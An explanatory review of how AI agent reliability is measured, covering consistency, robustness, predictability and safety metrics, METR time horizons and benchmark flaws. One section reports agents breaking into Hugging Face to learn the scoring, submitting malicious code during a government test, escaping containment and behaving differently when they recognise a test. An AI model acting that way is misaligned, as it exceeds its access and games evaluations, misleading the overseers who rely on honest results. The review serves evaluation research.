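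Rabanser and colleagues use five attempts per task, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. Agents will sometimes succeed or fail on all five attempts by chance, so an agent with a true score of 0.36 on every task will score 0.49 on average. An agent that succeeds half the time will average 0.2 instead of 0. A standard correction for small samples would remove this bias. Without it, scores from studies that used different numbers of attempts are not comparable.

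### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues looked for concerns that recur across safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and railways. They settled on four dimensions of reliability and defined twelve metrics, each ranging from 0 to 1. The table gives one formula for each dimension.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Behaving the same way on repeated attempts | Average of (2p − 1)² |
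| Robustness | Coping with changed conditions | Accuracy on reworded instructions ÷ accuracy on the originals, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Stating a confidence that matches the results | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Limiting the harm done | 1 − (share of tasks with a broken rule × average severity) |

Consistency also covers which actions an agent takes and in what order. Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test, but on the next attempt edits, reads and then tests. Both attempts have the same mix of actions, so the mix scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes in three steps, so the order scores 1 − ⅔, or 0.33. An agent that keeps changing its order of work is harder to audit, although Rabanser and colleagues accept that variety can be an advantage in creative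 work.

Because robustness is a ratio, an agent can be robust without being accurate. If rewording the instructions cuts one agent's accuracy from 80% to 60%, its robustness is 0.75. An agent that drops from 40% to 36% scores 0.9. Similar ratios measure robustness to faults, such as a tool timing out, and to harmless changes, such as a database returning its columns in a new order.

Predictability matters to anyone deciding which results to check. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence, its confidence is right on average, but users can't tell from it which tasks failed. That agent scores 0.84, while an equally accurate agent that reports 95% confidence on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.98.

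The predictability score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that always reports its own average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if that rate is 50%, and 0.95 if it is 95%. In both cases the agent reports the same confidence for every task, so its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail. Some of the improvement in predictability over time may therefore reflect higher accuracy.

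To measure safety, a second language model reads the record of each task, looks for broken rules and rates the worst one. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, an equal-weight average of the other three dimensions, because averaging can hide a rare catastrophe. But the safety score can hide one too. An agent that causes a disaster in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that breaks a minor rule in 4% of them. The researchers also publish a count of severe violations, which is more informative.

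An agent can also score well on these metrics by doing nothing. One that declined every task and reported zero confidence would score 1 for outcome consistency, predictability and safety.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The older models included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newer ones included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds.

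Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data.

Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. The overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, with large differences between the metrics:

| Measure | Result |
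|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Low for all models, with no steady improvement across both benchmarks |
| Route taken | Similar kinds of action each time, but in a varying order |
| Tool faults and changed formats | Most models close to the maximum |
| Reworded instructions | Large differences between models, with modest gains in the newest |
| Match between average confidence and success | Clearly better in recent models |
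| Higher confidence on successes than on failures | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Broken rules on τ-bench | Much rarer in the newest models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common kind |

Surprisingly, models handled a broken tool better than a rephrased request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

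The evidence on safety is limited. The main τ-bench results come from 26 tasks, so five attempts at each make 130 runs. By the 3/T rule, a model with no severe violations in 130 independent runs could still have a violation rate of up to 2.3%, and five attempts at the same task aren't independent. An airline that handles thousands of refunds a day would need a much tighter bound.

Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) per benchmark, and a different scaffold might give different results. They set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. Agents that run at a higher temperature may be less consistent than the results suggest.

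Rabanser and colleagues argue that these measures will not soon become redundant, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and developers keep writing harder ones. A model that completed every task would automatically be consistent, but the measures still matter for models that are merely very accurate. An agent that completes 99% of 10,000 tasks still fails 100, and it matters a great deal whether its operator can predict which ones.

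### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by the time a human expert needs for them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

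The task lengths at which an agent succeeds 50% and 80% of the time can differ widely. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 70 minutes for 80%. GPT-5.2 reached about 5.9 hours at 50%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours.

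A 12-hour horizon means that an agent has even odds of completing a task of that length, not that it can safely work alone for 12 hours. At the 80% horizon, the agent still fails one time in five, which few businesses would accept from an unattended agent. If the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 kept its shape, the horizon would be about 5 minutes at 95% success and 19 seconds at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 19-second figure therefore only illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

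The time horizon also makes it hard to tell Agents A and B apart. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. By the Princeton formula, its outcome consistency on these tasks would be between about 0.67 and 0.81. An agent with an even chance of success on every attempt would average 0.17 over six attempts per task, and would succeed on all six for under 2% of tasks, compared with about a third for GPT-5. METR already has the data to publish consistency beside each horizon, which would make the horizon a much more useful measure of reliability.

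The human times are a weak point. METR (2026) reports measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its current suite and relies on estimates for the others. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

Difficulty for an agent also does not rise evenly with the time a task takes people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending an agent's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

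The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The measure is therefore better for tracking progress than for deciding whether an agent is ready for a particular job.

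METR's time-horizon metric also does not measure harm. An agent that fails a four-hour task by stopping is scored the same as one that fails it by deleting the files. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark stops distinguishing between models when they solve too many of its tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that this was happening to its task suite and that the results had become more sensitive to analysis choices. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

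METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one new task, models had to design evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks will stay useful for longer, but people have to grade them, so repeating them often enough to measure consistency is expensive.

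Mistakes in a benchmark also matter more as agents improve, so a test for very reliable agents must have a lower error rate than the agents do. If 3% of the tasks have a wrong answer key and an agent fails 1% of the rest, it will appear to fail about 4% of all tasks, and about three-quarters of those apparent failures will come from the wrong answer keys.

Real benchmarks can be much worse than this. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy in every case. It also improved predictability, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, presumably because a faulty task can produce the same wrong mark every time.

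Agents may also find the answers to a published benchmark online. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating fresh variants of each task, with renamed fields, reordered data or new faults, and repeating the tests regularly. This would keep the benchmark useful for longer, but scores from different versions would be comparable only if the variants were equally hard.

### Agents that recognise a test

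A test is valid only if the agent behaves as it would in use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their containment or reached real systems. Two of these evaluations are also relevant to whether agents recognise tests.

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone can't show whether the newer models behave better in general or only when they recognise a test.

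In the other case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation the same month. METR's investigation in August concluded that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluators scored the test. Agents that look for the scoring rules may optimise for those rules instead of the task.

An agent's safety score can be misleading if the agent recognises when it is being tested. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks when it recognises a test and in 5% otherwise. If it recognises half of all tests, evaluators will measure a violation rate of 3%. If a new version recognises 90%, they will measure 1.4%, and the agent will seem about twice as safe even though it still breaks the rule in 5% of tasks in actual use.

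The other dimensions are probably less affected when an agent detects a test, since an agent that succeeds only some of the time can't become consistent just by detecting one. For safety, the best check would be for operators to compare violation rates in tests with those in their own logs of actual use, provided they look for violations equally thoroughly in both.

### Two more dimensions and an unsettled definition

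Researchers have begun to use the Princeton measures. In their September 2026 survey, Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers and statisticians, adopted all four dimensions and added two for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory. They also recommended all-of-k reporting.

Recoverability is whether people can detect a failure, stop it and undo it. Its measures include the average time to detect a failure, the average time to repair it and the share of attempted reversals that succeed. It is a valuable addition because deleting a database is a nuisance if there is a ten-minute-old backup but could ruin a company if there is none. Rabanser and colleagues left out maintainability because it depends more on the surrounding infrastructure than on the agent. That makes sense for comparing models, but less sense for a business, which deploys the infrastructure along with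 the model.

Governability is whether people can audit an agent's decisions, limit what it does over time and enforce obligations such as deleting personal data. It has no comparable numbers yet. It resembles the assessability half of the trustworthiness model from Máté and colleagues, which also had less standardised metrics than the other half.

Lassiter and Bent's survey, from the same month, organises metrics differently, by how far a system qualifies as an agent. Its headings include autonomy and goal-directed behaviour. Both surveys include consistency and robustness, but Lassiter and Bent put them under interaction with the environment.

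A more serious disagreement is over what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer as a failure if it came from unsound reasoning, and as a success any case where an agent recognised that it lacked support for an answer and referred the question to a person. Suppose an agent answers 80 of 100 requests correctly, 10 of those 80 by faulty reasoning, gets 5 wrong and justifiably refers 15 to staff. Its failure rate is 20% if only correct answers count as successes, 5% if referrals count too, and 15% under the definition from Pan and colleagues. Rewarding justified referrals seems right for unattended agents. The rule about reasoning is harder to apply because, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

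### What carries over from safety engineering

Several engineering practices work for agents with little change. Engineers can list the ways an agent might fail and rank them by severity, inject faults to see how it responds, record incidents, and rerun the affected tests whenever someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools. Pan and colleagues compare retraining a model to repairing a machine, since engineers can check after either one whether failures became less frequent.

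Pan and colleagues also want an independent gate, which the agent cannot switch off, to check every action with outside effects. The gate could be conventional software that blocks any refund above $500 without a supervisor's approval. Like the simple channel in Burns and Littlewood's design, it would be easy to verify, but it could enforce only rules that someone can write down. For example, the $500 rule would let through a $50 refund to the wrong customer.

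Multiplying the reliabilities of components works as badly for agents as it did for redundant software. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If two such agents check each other's work and each misses 10% of errors, together they could still miss close to 10%, rather than the 1% that multiplication would give.

The classical failure rate is the hardest measure to apply to AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues explain that it needs a clear definition of failure, fixed operating conditions and a stable operational profile, and that general-purpose agents have none of these. Users can ask for almost anything, and the websites and tools an agent relies on keep changing. Nobody knows what share of use each kind of task makes up, so error rates can't be weighted by task in the way Dong and colleagues weighted them for images. Rabanser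 and colleagues therefore present their metrics as a working substitute until the field can define failure, operating conditions and operational profiles for these agents.

Exposure data are also missing for agents. Such data let Pan and colleagues estimate trends in self-driving cars' disengagements per mile when they reanalysed California's reports for December 2017 to November 2019. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony.ai's by about 14%. Waymo's fell by about 2%, which was not distinguishable from no change after allowing for more variation between months than chance would predict. For agents, exposure could be measured in hours of work or tool calls, but Pan and colleagues found no public field records that link agents' failures to exposure. Registries of agent incidents can't provide a rate because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

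The problem is smaller for an agent with a narrow job. An airline can log every request its customers make, so it can estimate an operational profile for its refund agent. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a week, one week without a failure would support a claim that it fails less than once in about 3,300 requests, assuming that staff check every result and that failures are independent. The claim would hold only for that airline's refund agent, and only until customers changed their requests or the supplier changed the model.
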